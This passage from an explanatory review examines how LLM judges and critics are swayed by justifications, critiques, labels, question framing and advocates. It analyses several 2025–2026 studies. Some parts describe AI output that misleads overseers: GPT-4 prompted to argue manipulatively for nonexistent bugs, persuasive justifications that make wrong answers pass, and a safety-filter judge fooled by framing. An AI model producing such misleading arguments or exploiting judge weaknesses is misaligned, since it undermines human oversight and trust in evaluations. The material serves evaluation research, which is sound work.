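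Tests against expert rubrics suggest that the training did more good than harm. On 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research, rubrics from the three GenRubric models ranked eight answers in an order closer to the experts' than rubrics from the same models before training. The largest model reached a rank correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.16 before training and 0.43 for GPT-5.2. Its rubrics were also about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, which may have helped by breaking ties. However, the eight answers came from models ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, so part of the correlation could come from rubrics that favour the thorough style of strong models. Testing on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from a single model would show how much of the correlation remains without those differences between models. Such pairs could also be used in training, to reward each criterion for how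 well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones instead of for how widely its scores vary.

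## Whether explanations and critiques help a reader find errors

A model's answer usually comes with a justification, such as the working behind a result, and a second model may add a critique. To test whether this text helps, researchers have some readers, either people or other models, judge each answer with the text and others judge it without. They then compare how often each group accepts correct answers and how often it accepts incorrect ones.

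Persuasive text can make readers accept more correct answers and more incorrect ones, so both acceptance rates are needed to measure its effect. Suppose readers accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones without a justification, and 90% and 60% with one. If nine answers in ten are correct, the readers' accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, so the justifications look helpful. But Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and on a test set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, accuracy would fall from 70% to 65%.

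### Balanced verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, turned this comparison into a single score. A reader first accepts or rejects each answer after seeing only the question and the final answer. This verdict and the correctness label together put the answer into one of four cells. A reader then judges the answer again with the justification, and the score is the mean accuracy over the four cells:

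balanced verifiability = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) ÷ 4,

where each *a* is the share of right verdicts in one cell when the reader sees the justification. The table shows the accuracy of two unhelpful readers in each cell.

| Answer | Verdict without the justification | Reader who accepts everything | Reader who repeats the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accept | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Reject | 1 | 0 |
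| Incorrect | Reject | 0 | 1 |
| Incorrect | Accept | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced verifiability | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5 regardless of the share that is correct, and so does a reader who ignores the justifications and repeats the first verdict. The last cell matters most for safety because it contains the incorrect answers that looked right at first, where a good justification would expose an error the reader had missed.

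A score above 0.5 doesn't prove that the justifications help. Suppose a reader ignores them and is right 80% of the time on every attempt, regardless of their previous verdict. This reader would be right 80% of the time in all four cells and score 0.8. Having readers judge the answers twice without justifications would show how much of the score comes from inconsistent verdicts.

Zhu and colleagues also let their LLM readers write up to 256 tokens of reasoning when they saw only the answer, but made them reply immediately when they saw the justification. They chose this setup because it brought the models' verdicts closest to people's. Because the two conditions differed in this way, the score is better for comparing justifications read under the same conditions than for measuring how much any of them helped.

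### Students, models and clinicians as readers

In this comparison, 19 university students judged answers to 40 competition maths problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight others without, and could not use paper or a calculator. Three small models, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged all 40. The table shows their accuracy.

| Reader | Without justification | With justification |
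|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.836 | 0.809 |
| LLMs, immediate verdict | 0.550 | 0.848 |
| LLMs, short reasoning first | 0.850 | 0.908 |

The students did slightly worse with justifications, but the sample is too small to show that the justifications hurt. With about 150 verdicts in each condition, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 11 percentage points to a gain of 6. The students had passed a screening test in which they judged worked solutions, so they may be better at judging answers than most readers. The averages combine correct and incorrect answers, so they don't show whether the justifications made the students more willing to accept an answer.

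The justifications helped the LLM readers less than the rise from 0.550 to 0.848 suggests. Zhu and colleagues used immediate verdicts on the answers alone to pick ten answers for each of four cells. Two of the cells consist of wrong first verdicts, so the models probably started near 0.5 by design. The same models also reached 0.850 without justifications when they reasoned a little first. The justifications mostly replaced reasoning that the models could do themselves, and added only about six points when the models also reasoned.

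Expert readers may have more trouble with justifications for questions they can't easily answer. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of solutions with expert comments on their errors. For one part of it, clinicians answered 319 multiple-choice medical questions while reading GPT-4's discussion of the options. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-4 was wrong on 80% of them. The clinicians could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question.

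One clinician, who answered all the questions, agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the first 149. Recchia and colleagues then told the clinicians that the model did poorly on such questions. On the remaining 170, this clinician's agreement with GPT-4 fell to 57.6%, while agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians, who split the questions among themselves, showed no significant change.

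No group answered the questions without GPT-4's text, so the study can't show how much of the agreement came from persuasion. The clinicians might have made the same mistakes on their own, and some disagreements with the answer key may reflect differences between British and American practice. But the change after the warning suggests that one reader had been trusting the text too much.

### Justifications from better models

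Zhu and colleagues also compared justifications from two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, at successive stages of training. One stage was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses to write more like the preferred one. Some wrong answers to primary school maths problems looked right to LLM readers without a justification. The readers rejected 71.7% of these answers when they saw justifications Tulu wrote before preference training, and 60.2% when they saw ones it wrote afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers more convincing by making the text more fluent.

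Their full results look more like a shift towards leniency than a general loss of discrimination. The two models and four benchmarks give eight comparisons of results before and after preference training. In all eight, after training, readers with justifications accepted more of the wrong answers that had been rejected without them, and also more of the correct answers that had been rejected. Balanced verifiability fell in two comparisons and rose in six, including Tulu on competition maths, where it rose from 0.755 to 0.779.

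Preference training changed Tulu's answers as well as its writing. Its accuracy on the primary school problems rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, roughly halving its wrong answers. If the errors it stopped making were mostly the obvious ones, readers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors even if the justifications were no more persuasive.

This problem also affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3 answered 95.9% of the primary school problems correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 77.9% correctly. Of the wrong answers that had looked right without a justification, readers who saw the justification rejected 59.5% of Llama's but only 7.3% of DeepSeek's. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models tend to have the lowest balanced verifiability. Their results mostly fit this, but there are exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time on competition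 maths and had the highest balanced verifiability of the seven models there, at 0.833.

A strong model's remaining errors may be harder to spot, especially for readers as small as these three. Some may also be correct answers marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong for 1% of questions and DeepSeek answers those questions correctly, they account for about a quarter of its apparent errors on the primary school problems and two-thirds on competition maths, where its accuracy was 98.5%.

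DeepSeek's justifications rarely reveal the errors that remain, which is still a problem for anyone who relies on them. But the comparison can't show that the writing is the cause. Testing that would require keeping the answers the same and changing only the justifications.

### Changing the style or adding information

Zhu and colleagues had Tulu rewrite justifications from three small models as numbered steps, formal prose, or shorter text without repetition, keeping the final answers unchanged. On primary school maths, every style lowered balanced verifiability for every model, by 0.015 to 0.080. Shortening lowered it the most, possibly because it removed intermediate results that would have exposed an error. The effects were mixed on competition maths, where they ranged from −0.017 to +0.030, and on factual questions.

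Making uncertain answers sound uncertain didn't help much either. The researchers ranked answers by the model's own confidence, using three measures, and rewrote the least confident ones to express doubt. If the measures had identified the wrong answers, rewriting only some of the answers would have worked best. In most cases it was best to rewrite all of them or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02, so the model's confidence was evidently too weak an indicator of which answers were wrong.

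Two methods that added information worked better. The first compares an answer with several alternative answers to the same question and rewrites the justification to point out where they disagree. It raised balanced verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083 for all three models on both sets of maths problems. It was unreliable on factual questions, and lowered Tulu's score by 0.069 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The alternative answers may have repeated the same misconceptions, leaving no disagreement to point out.

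The second method splits a justification into claims, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each one, and inserts a note after every claim that Sonnet labels wrong or unverifiable. It raised the score for all three models on both sets of factual questions, by 0.026 to 0.086. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, readers rejected 29.3% of the wrong answers that had looked right at first when they read Llama's original justifications, and 50.9% when the notes were added.

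However, the notes are verdicts from another judge, Sonnet 4.5, which is a stronger model than the readers, and they may have followed its notes without checking anything. One could test this by telling other readers only that Sonnet judged the answer wrong. If they did as well as readers of the annotated justifications, the benefit would come from Sonnet's verdict and not from the explanation.

### Why a critic must also see correct answers

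Critiques are also meant to help readers find errors, by pointing out faults that they can then check. Recchia and colleagues report that in experiments Saunders and colleagues ran in 2022, people who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. But a count of flaws found doesn't show how readers treat good answers, so the critic also has to review correct answers, just as a test set for judges needs error-free controls.

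A model asked to find faults tends to report them, even in correct work. Recchia and colleagues needed an argument against each of 648 programs, about half of which were correct. They told GPT-4 to "point out the bug" and, when this didn't work, to write as a possibly manipulative programmer who would argue for a bug even if there was none. They ended up with an argument against every program. They wanted these arguments for research, but a user who asks a model "What is wrong with this program?" may unknowingly get an argument against a correct one. It is safer to ask whether the program is correct and to let the model answer that it found no errors.

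A critic can also reach the right verdict but name the wrong fault. Programmers who reviewed the arguments found problems in 323 of the 648 that argued for the correct verdict. An argument might blame a faulty program's failure on a bug that isn't there. A test that checks only verdicts would count this as a success, but someone who used the argument to fix the program would waste time on the wrong line.

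The 50% share is a poor guide to current critics. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the arguments, and Recchia and colleagues deliberately chose faulty programs that it had failed to recognise as faulty. The prompts for its arguments against these programs stated that there was a bug, so it may often have been guessing what the bug was.

Checking whether a critic has found the right fault requires labels that identify it. Another part of the collection provides these for 191 graduate-level science questions, each with a flawed solution whose first wrong step is recorded. Experts accepted or revised these solutions with the aim of fooling non-experts. The performance of critics from early 2025 varied widely across the collection, and human experts did better than the best model on some tasks.

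For a critic, recall is the share of known faults that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that name real faults. A critic that reports every suspicion will catch more real faults than one that reports only what it is sure of, but it will also invent more. An early example of this trade-off is OpenAI's bug-finding critic of 2024. Recchia and colleagues describe how McAleese and colleagues trained critics using model-written programs in which contractors had inserted subtle bugs. Researchers have since applied critics to longer and less formal documents, where the same trade-off appears.

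### False alarms in a review of requirements

Before engineers design a system, they write requirements, which are sentences that state what it must do. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested whether off-the-shelf models could find faults in requirements. The test used 13 requirements for a robotic mechanism on the International Space Station and nine quality criteria, such as whether a requirement is necessary, complete and unambiguous, giving 117 combinations of requirement and criterion. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, labelled each combination separately, then discussed their disagreements until they settled them. The evaluators found an issue in about 26% of the combinations.

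Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed the requirements 100 times. In the median run, it found 33% of the issues and flagged 11% of the combinations that had none. Sound combinations were almost three times as common as faulty ones, so a typical review raised about as many false alarms as it found real issues.

| | Issue present | No issue |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 77 |

About half of the flags are therefore false alarms. The accuracy is 74%, the same as for a reviewer who flagged nothing. Still, a flag is three times as likely for a real issue as for a sound combination, so it raises the probability of an issue from 26% to about 50%. The absence of a flag lowers the probability only to 21%.

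False alarms accumulate when a critic checks many things. If each of the nine criteria independently has an 11% chance of a false alarm, the critic will flag a flawless requirement at least once 65% of the time. It will flag a requirement with two real issues at least once about 80% of the time. An engineer who sends back every flagged requirement will therefore send back most of the flawless ones.

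The results also varied widely, with Opus 4.7 finding between about 13% and 50% of the issues in a single run. Over all models and runs, the best Anthropic model found a median of 47% with the same 11% false-alarm rate, so nearly 60% of its flags would be right. Newer models were not consistently better. The models almost always missed issues with necessity and correctness, which require understanding what the system is for.

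Thirteen requirements are a small sample for drawing conclusions about critics in general. The prompt also asked about all nine criteria at once and gave no examples, and Peng and colleagues found that judges of programming logs did worse when one request covered several criteria. Some of the false alarms may be real issues that the experts missed, but the experts reviewed every combination, so this is less likely than in most tests of critics.

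### When the list of known faults is incomplete

Most documents have no complete list of faults, so a criticism may be right even if it matches no listed fault. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) makes this argument for a system that looks for unstated limitations in research papers.

1. Five critics, all the same model with different instructions, look for problems of scope, method, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each supports its criticism with a quotation from the paper.
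2. The same model, now instructed to answer as the paper's authors, replies to each criticism, and the critic revises or withdraws it.
3. A moderator decides whether the criticism stands and may ask for up to two more specific ones.
4. A final review considers each surviving criticism from all five points of view.

In one case, a critic first objected to a sound synthesis paper's claim of "broad applicability". After the reply, the critic objected only that the experiments were limited to single instruments playing one note at a time.

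The researchers tested the system on 100 papers whose limitations were known from peer reviews and later publications. Of the system's criticisms, 40.3% matched a known limitation, and its first ten criticisms covered 36.1% of the known limitations. With a single prompt, the same model's figures were 14.4% and 18.6%. The researchers also examined 100 of the system's unmatched criticisms.

| Unmatched criticism | Share |
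|---|---|
| Real, but more specific than the limitation on the list | 40% |
| Plausible, but not recorded by any reviewer or later paper | 27% |
| Already acknowledged in the paper | 20% |
| Factually wrong | 13% |

By this count, 67% of the unmatched criticisms were not strictly errors. If the 13% holds for all unmatched criticisms, only about 8% of the system's output is factually wrong. A criticism can be unmatched without being invented, because the collection has fewer than five known limitations per paper on average and no reviewer writes down everything.

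But the researchers sorted the criticisms themselves and acknowledge that their judgement may be biased. Bias matters most for the 27%, where they had to decide whether a complaint that nobody else had made was reasonable. The sample is also small, so the share of factual errors could be anywhere from 8% to 21%. Independent experts would give a more reliable count, particularly if they judged matched and unmatched criticisms together without knowing which were which.

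The system's filters also removed few criticisms. The prompts allow a critic to report nothing, and the theory critic withdrew its criticism of the sound synthesis paper because the paper contained no proofs. But only 13.6% of the lines of criticism ended this way. The final review was instructed to reject criticisms that were invalid or already stated in the paper. It rejected only 2 of the 908 it considered, and a third of the unmatched criticisms that passed had one of these faults.

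The choice of critics affected what they found. Fairness accounted for 18.5% of the system's criticisms but only 0.9% of the known limitations. A critic told to look for fairness problems in every paper is likely to report more of them, whether or not they matter. *Tree-of-Concerns* instead presents the difference as correcting a blind spot among reviewers, who may well neglect fairness.

Asking for more detail lowered precision much more than it raised coverage. When the researchers let the system pursue its criticisms one level deeper, the number of follow-up branches rose from 5.2 to 14.8 per paper. Coverage rose by 1.3 points, to 37.4%, while precision fell from 40.3% to 22.1%. Many of the extra criticisms divided a specific complaint into narrower or overlapping ones. Even if they were all true, they could give the reader more to check without revealing much that was new.

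### True criticisms that don't affect the verdict

Every paper has limitations, so a critic could make true criticisms of any paper. The 67% figure therefore doesn't show whether the criticisms would help an editor decide which papers to accept. They would help only if the criticisms, or at least the serious ones, differed between sound and unsound papers.

The two programs for finding the largest number in a non-empty list show the difference. Program A, which is correct, starts from the first number in the list, and program B starts from zero.

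| Criticism | True of program A | True of program B | Makes the program incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has no comments." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "It fails on an empty list." | Yes | No | No |
| "It returns 0 for the list −3, −7." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "It changes the order of the list." | No | No | No |

The second criticism is the most misleading because it is true only of program A, the correct one. Program A fails on an empty list, which has no first number, while program B returns 0. But the request specified a non-empty list, so this doesn't make program A wrong. A reader who counted true criticisms would find two against each program.

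Whether an error justifies rejecting a solution depends on the definition of "correct". Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 plant errors in solutions to 95 university-level problems, and four of the altered solutions still ended with the right answer despite serious calculation errors. A critic that correctly points out one of these errors gives the reader grounds to reject the solution if the reader has to assess all of it, but not if only the final answer counts.

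A critic can help by stating whether each fault makes the answer incorrect. Researchers can then measure how often the critic reports at least one such fault in correct answers and in incorrect ones. These judgments also need checking, since critics may exaggerate. In *Tree-of-Concerns*, each critic's claims were rated major or minor, and the final review lowered the severity of 17.1% of them.

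## When the same evidence is used for opposite verdicts

If a critic can make true remarks about both a correct program and an incorrect one, a judge may be able to use the same evidence to support either verdict. A label flip tests for this by reversing the decision shown to the judge while leaving all the evidence unchanged. For example, the judge might see a program with the decision "incorrect" and say whether it accepts that decision, then do the same when the decision is "correct".

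Suppose a judge assesses 100 items twice in this way, once with the right decision and once with the wrong one.

| | Accepts the right decision | Rejects the right decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the wrong decision | 30 | 5 |
| Rejects the wrong decision | 55 | 10 |

The judge accepts 85% of the right decisions and 35% of the wrong ones, so its Youden's J is 0.5. With these rates, it could accept both decisions on anywhere from 20 to 35 of the 100 items. It does so on 30, where the same evidence was used for both verdicts, and these items account for 30 of its 35 false acceptances.

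The judge's verdict on the opposite decision also affects how reliable its first verdict is. If a decision has a 50% chance of being right, that chance rises to 71% when the judge accepts it, and to 92% (55 of 60) if the judge also rejects the opposite decision. If the judge accepts both, the chance returns to 50%, because the judge is equally likely to accept both whether the first decision is right or wrong. Users can sort items by these pairs of verdicts without knowing which decisions are right.

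The judge accepts only the wrong decision on 5 items. This is a different problem, because its verdicts are consistent but wrong, and a reference answer or a more capable judge might help. It rejects both decisions on 10 items, which suggests that the prompt or the cut-off is too strict, because one of the two decisions must be right. Some contradictions will also come from the judge's ordinary variation between runs. Showing it the same decision twice for some of the items gives an estimate of how many.

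### Why a good judge's score should change

*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (Ravideshik and Kejriwal, 2026) uses label flips on a task where a program decides whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing. For example, one database might have an entry for the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious*, while the other has an entry for the whole film series that lists the same name and director. The program labels each pair "match" or "non-match", and an LLM judge scores that decision from 0 to 10.

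The study used three prompts. The detailed one took the judge through eight steps and told it to use only the evidence supplied. The short one asked how well justified the decision was. The label-free one showed no decision and asked how likely the two entries were to match. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7. Some pairs came from general databases (DBpedia paired with Wikidata or YAGO) and others from two medical vocabularies.

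When the judges could see the decision, their AUC ranged from 0.12 to 0.87 and was often well below 0.5. Without the decision, the same models distinguished matches from non-matches almost perfectly on some sets of pairs, with an AUC of 0.98 to 1.00. With the detailed prompt, flipping the decision changed the score by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs, depending on the judge and the data. Ravideshik and Kejriwal attribute the low AUC to "anchor bias", a tendency to justify whatever decision the judge sees.

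However, large changes in the score are not a sign of this bias. A judge that justified every decision would give both versions a high score, so flipping the decision would hardly change the score. A perfect judge that used the whole scale would change its score from 10 to 0. The table compares these two extremes with GPT-4o-mini and Opus 4.7 on DBpedia–YAGO pairs labelled by NeuSymEA, one of the alignment programs.

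| Judge | Average change in score | Changes of more than two points |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every decision | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, detailed prompt | 4.3 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini, short prompt | 7.5 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 8.0 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.5 | 99% |
| Always right | 10 | 100% |

Ravideshik and Kejriwal found that more capable judges reacted more strongly to flips, which they call the "frontier model paradox". They acknowledge that a good judge has to react to a flip and that stronger judges may just be better at noticing wrong decisions. That explanation fits these pairs so well that little of the paradox remains. GPT-4o-mini with the detailed prompt comes closest to using the same evidence for opposite verdicts, since its score changed by two points or less in 43% of pairs.

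### What the low AUC compares

Ravideshik and Kejriwal describe their AUC as the probability that a correct decision scores higher than an incorrect one, but their other figures suggest that it compares something else. If their description were right, an AUC of 0.12 would be a very poor result.

Each test used a sample of 250 pairs that the alignment program had matched and 250 random pairs treated as non-matches. On the DBpedia–YAGO data, the alignment program NeuSymEA finds the right partner for 97.3% of entries, and almost every random pair really is a non-match, so about 493 of the 500 decisions should be correct. If precision is the share of accepted decisions that are correct, even a judge that accepted all 500 would have a precision of about 99%. The published figures for GPT-4o with the short prompt are 50% precision and 100% recall. These figures make sense if the calculation counted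 "match" decisions as positive, because exactly half of the decisions are matches. In that case, the AUC probably compares the scores of matches with those of non-matches, whether or not the decisions are correct.

On this reading, GPT-4o's AUC of 0.12 means only that it usually scored non-matches higher than matches, with an average difference of 1.1 points out of 10. This is a reasonable way to score correct decisions, since two random entries are obviously different, while even a true match leaves some doubt.

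Flipping the labels compares scores for correct and incorrect decisions, which the AUC was meant to do. On 100 pairs sampled in the same way, flipping the decision changed GPT-4o's score by 7.9 points on average, and by more than two points every time. Nearly all of the original decisions were correct and GPT-4o gave correct decisions high scores, so the scores must have fallen when the decisions became wrong. GPT-4o was therefore very good at telling right decisions from wrong ones on these pairs, even though it had the lowest AUC of any judge in the study.

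Ravideshik and Kejriwal acknowledge that random non-matches are easy, but argue that this makes their findings conservative, because harder pairs could only leave the results the same or make them worse. If the AUC compares matches with non-matches, harder pairs are more likely to improve the results. Judges would be less sure about harder non-matches and score them lower, which would bring the AUC closer to 0.5 even though the judges were no better.

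The highest AUC with the decision visible, 0.87, may have a different cause. It comes from DBpedia–YAGO pairs labelled by EasyEA, another alignment program, on which the label-free prompt did no better than chance. GPT-4o rated about 63% of the supposed non-matches as matches, compared with almost none of the non-matches sampled for NeuSymEA from the same databases. This difference may have arisen because many of the supposed non-matches were true matches. Ravideshik and Kejriwal instead attribute it to near-identical names and a weaker alignment program. That is less likely, because EasyEA is right for 94.7% of these entries, and random pairs should be equally easy whichever program they are sampled for. A judge that correctly gave low scores to wrong "non-match" decisions would also get a high AUC.

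Opus 4.7 may have accepted many wrong matches in the medical data. EasyEA finds the right partner for only 51.8% of the medical entries, so if the sampled matches were equally unreliable, about 120 of the 250 were wrong. With a cut-off of 5, Opus 4.7 accepted 241 of the 250, so it would have accepted at least 111 wrong ones. Flipping the decision can't reveal this on its own, because the score also changes by many points when a judge accepts a wrong match and rejects the right alternative. The label-free prompt doesn't solve the problem either, because its AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the medical pairs shows only that the models could tell plausible pairs from random ones, not that they could tell true matches from near misses.

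The prompts are also difficult to compare because the label-free one changes the task from checking a decision to making a prediction. Ravideshik and Kejriwal note that they can't attribute the improvement solely to hiding the decision. In their example of the film and the film series, the shared name misled the judge whether or not the decision was hidden. It gave the correct decision, "non-match", 3 out of 10, and without a decision it predicted a match with a confidence of 8.

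A fairer comparison would turn the label-free prediction into a verdict by accepting the program's decision only if the prediction agrees with it. Researchers could then compare how often each method accepts right and wrong decisions. For label flips, reporting how many items fall into each of the four cells would also help. Counting score changes of more than two points is a poor substitute, because a score that falls from 10 to 7 may still count as acceptance.

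Ravideshik and Kejriwal also ran the reverse test, keeping the decision and changing the evidence. When they replaced the names in the medical pairs with anonymous identifiers, 18% to 69% of the scores fell by more than two points. When they removed half of the other evidence, at most 7% did. The judges evidently relied mostly on the names. This may be reasonable, since the name of a disease may be the best evidence of which disease an entry describes. But it means that a judge's list of supporting facts may have had little to do with its score.

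### Labels that should make no difference

In the entity-alignment study, the label was the decision the judge had to assess, so a good judge had to respond to it. Other labels, such as the name of an answer's author, should have no effect if the judge is meant to assess the content. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested such labels by asking five small open models, all from 2024 or earlier, to choose the better of two summaries of a document or call a tie.

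For most of the tests, one language model wrote both summaries, as paraphrases with the same content. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the summaries under four conditions:

- Blind: the summaries had no labels.
- True labels: the first was labelled as the work of an LLM and the second as that of an older summarisation program.
- Flipped labels: the two labels changed places.
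- Placebo labels: the summaries had credible-looking badges that carried no useful information.

An LLM had written both summaries in each pair, so the "true" labels were not literally true. The table shows how often each judge chose the first summary in 1,000 comparisons when it gave a verdict followed by a brief explanation. No judge called a tie, although the prompt allowed it.

| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
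|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, but the experiment does not show that the judges believed what the labels said. Without labels, each judge split its choices almost evenly, but with true labels, three of them chose the first summary every time. A judge that simply favoured the "LLM" label would have switched to the second summary when the labels were swapped, and none did. Without that flipped condition, the results would have looked like a preference for LLMs. Tapwal and colleagues describe the flipped-label results as anchoring on misleading labels, but in their own breakdown the judges moved away from the summary that the label favoured.

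In a further test, the judges gave a verdict with flipped labels, then were shown the true labels and could revise it. They changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases, but the labels themselves may not be the reason. The correction may have prompted the change by implying that the first verdict was wrong. Mistral changed its verdict in 76% of cases after the correction, even though it always chose the first summary under either set of labels when shown only one set. Asking the judges to reconsider without changing the labels would show how often they change their verdict anyway.

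### Whether the explanation follows the label

A judge can keep its verdict when the labels change but give different reasons for it. Tapwal and colleagues compared explanations from the blind and labelled conditions in cases where the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between the explanations ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 for identical texts to 1 for maximally different ones.

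These figures are hard to interpret. Under the paper's formula, two texts with nothing in common would be about 0.5 apart, so a distance above 0.75 would mean the explanations were close to opposites. This is unlikely for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The study also lacks a baseline for how far explanations differ when the judge repeats the task with slightly different wording.

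A second measure was whether an explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the label-favoured choice or to one of its opposite. About 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's were closer to the favoured choice, compared with no more than about 10% for the other three models. Without the same measure for explanations written in the blind condition, it isn't clear how much of this the labels caused. For the two most affected models, placebo labels gave similar figures to the other labels, so the content of the label may not have mattered much.

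The verdicts are better evidence than either measure of the explanations. Checking an explanation's claims would test it more directly. If a judge calls a summary "more complete" under one set of labels and "less complete" under the other, at least one of those claims is false, and a reader can find out which by looking at the document.

### Recording the evidence before choosing

Tapwal and colleagues also tested two ways of making judges less sensitive to labels. One asks the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before it gives a verdict. The other, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, separates the evidence from the choice:

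1. The judge writes notes on each summary for each of the four criteria and supports every note with a quotation or a reference to a passage. It gives no verdict.
2. It can no longer edit the notes, and scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only what they contain.
3. The scores are added up to produce the verdict, and the judge justifies it from the notes.

The table shows the share of pairs that the judges called ties, averaged over all five.

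| Method | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four criteria, then a verdict | 76% | 14% | 14% | 16% |
| Evidence recorded first | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

The four criteria alone did not protect the judges from the labels' influence. The judges called most pairs ties when there were no labels, but usually chose a side when there were. When they recorded the evidence first, the share of ties stayed almost the same with or without labels, and the few verdicts that chose a side were split about evenly between the two summaries. Recording the evidence first also reduced the share of verdicts that changed after flipped labels were corrected to between 5% and 22%.

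This is a large improvement on these pairs, where a tie was usually the right verdict, but a judge that always called a tie would have done better. The results can't show whether judges that record evidence first still recognise the better summary when the two differ in quality. Adding up four whole-number scores may also produce many ties by itself, especially if the judge gives most summaries the same scores.

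Anyone using this method to judge correctness should therefore test it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers as well as on equivalent ones. A useful method would call ties on the equivalent pairs and pick the correct answer in the others. Comparing it with a version that skips the fixed notes but keeps the separate scores would show whether fixing the notes helps. The method can also fail in the first step. If the judge's notes on program B don't include a test with negative numbers, a verdict based only on the notes will miss the fault.

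### Asking whether an answer is incorrect

Reversing the question is another way to find contradictions. A judge can be asked "Is this answer correct?" and, in a separate request, "Is this answer incorrect?" If every answer must be one or the other, the judge should say yes to exactly one question. Saying yes to both suggests a tendency to agree, and saying no to both suggests a tendency to disagree.

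Promptfoo's *LLM Judge Framing Bias* (2026), an entry in a database of LLM security problems, summarises a study that tested 14 models in this way, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-5. The models contradicted themselves often, and more than random variation would explain. Llama models tended to agree with the question, while OpenAI's models tended to disagree. The entry is evidence that the problem exists, but it gives no rates, so it can't be used to estimate how serious the problem is for a particular judge.

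In one example, a chatbot explains how to start a car without a key. The judge answers yes both when asked whether the response gave concrete guidance and when asked whether it avoided giving any. A safety filter that used only the second question would let the response through.

When a judge's tendency to agree is equally strong for both questions, combining the answers cancels it:

combined score = ½ [share of yes to "correct?" + share of no to "incorrect?"].

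Suppose that, without a tendency to answer yes, a judge would answer yes to "correct?" 70% of the time and to "incorrect?" 30% of the time. If the tendency raises both figures by 15 points, to 85% and 45%, the judge answers no to "incorrect?" 55% of the time, and the combined score is still (85% + 55%) ÷ 2 = 70%. The correction works less well if the tendency is stronger for one question than for the other.

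Some contradictions arise because the two questions differ slightly in meaning. A judge may call an answer "correct" because its conclusion is right and "incorrect" because one of its steps is wrong. Both verdicts could then be reasonable, and the remedy is a clearer definition of "correct". It is worth reading a sample of the contradictions before concluding that the judge is unreliable.

Promptfoo recommends asking both forms of the question and sending contradictory cases to a person. It also suggests combining judges that tend to agree and judges that tend to disagree. This may bring the overall acceptance rate closer to the true share of correct answers, but it helps identify which answers are correct only if the judges' verdicts already carry information about that. A judge can also answer both forms consistently and be wrong, so asking both doesn't replace labelled answers.

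### One advocate or two

Unlike labels and questions, arguments give the judge a reason to change its verdict. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. The simplest alternative is a single advocate who argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It gets 75 right without any arguments, 95 when an advocate argues for the right answer, and 45 when an advocate argues for the wrong one. If the advocate is equally likely to argue for either answer, the judge's accuracy averages 70%. The judge accepts the advocate's answer on 95 questions when that answer is right and on 55 when it is wrong, so on at least 50 questions it accepts whichever answer the advocate argues for.

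Suppose the judge is right 73% of the time after a debate. Debate is then better than a single advocate, but worse than no arguments. Comparing debate only with a single advocate would not show that debate lowers the judge's accuracy, so a test should also measure accuracy without arguments.

Hearing both sides helps when the advocate for the right answer can make a point that the judge can check and the other side can't match. For example, if someone defends program B, an opponent can point to the list −3, −7, and the judge can run the program on it. If the judge heard only the defender, it would have to come up with that test itself.

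A debate helps much less if the judge can't check the claims or if both advocates share a misconception. It can even do harm if the advocates differ in skill, because the judge may choose a wrong answer that was argued better.

### How far skilled advocates sway a judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, measured how an advocate's skill affects LLM judges' decisions in legal disputes. They chose 15 appeals on which the court's judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote 1,200 arguments in total for the two sides. Twenty LLM judge set-ups, some using the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side and named the party that should win.

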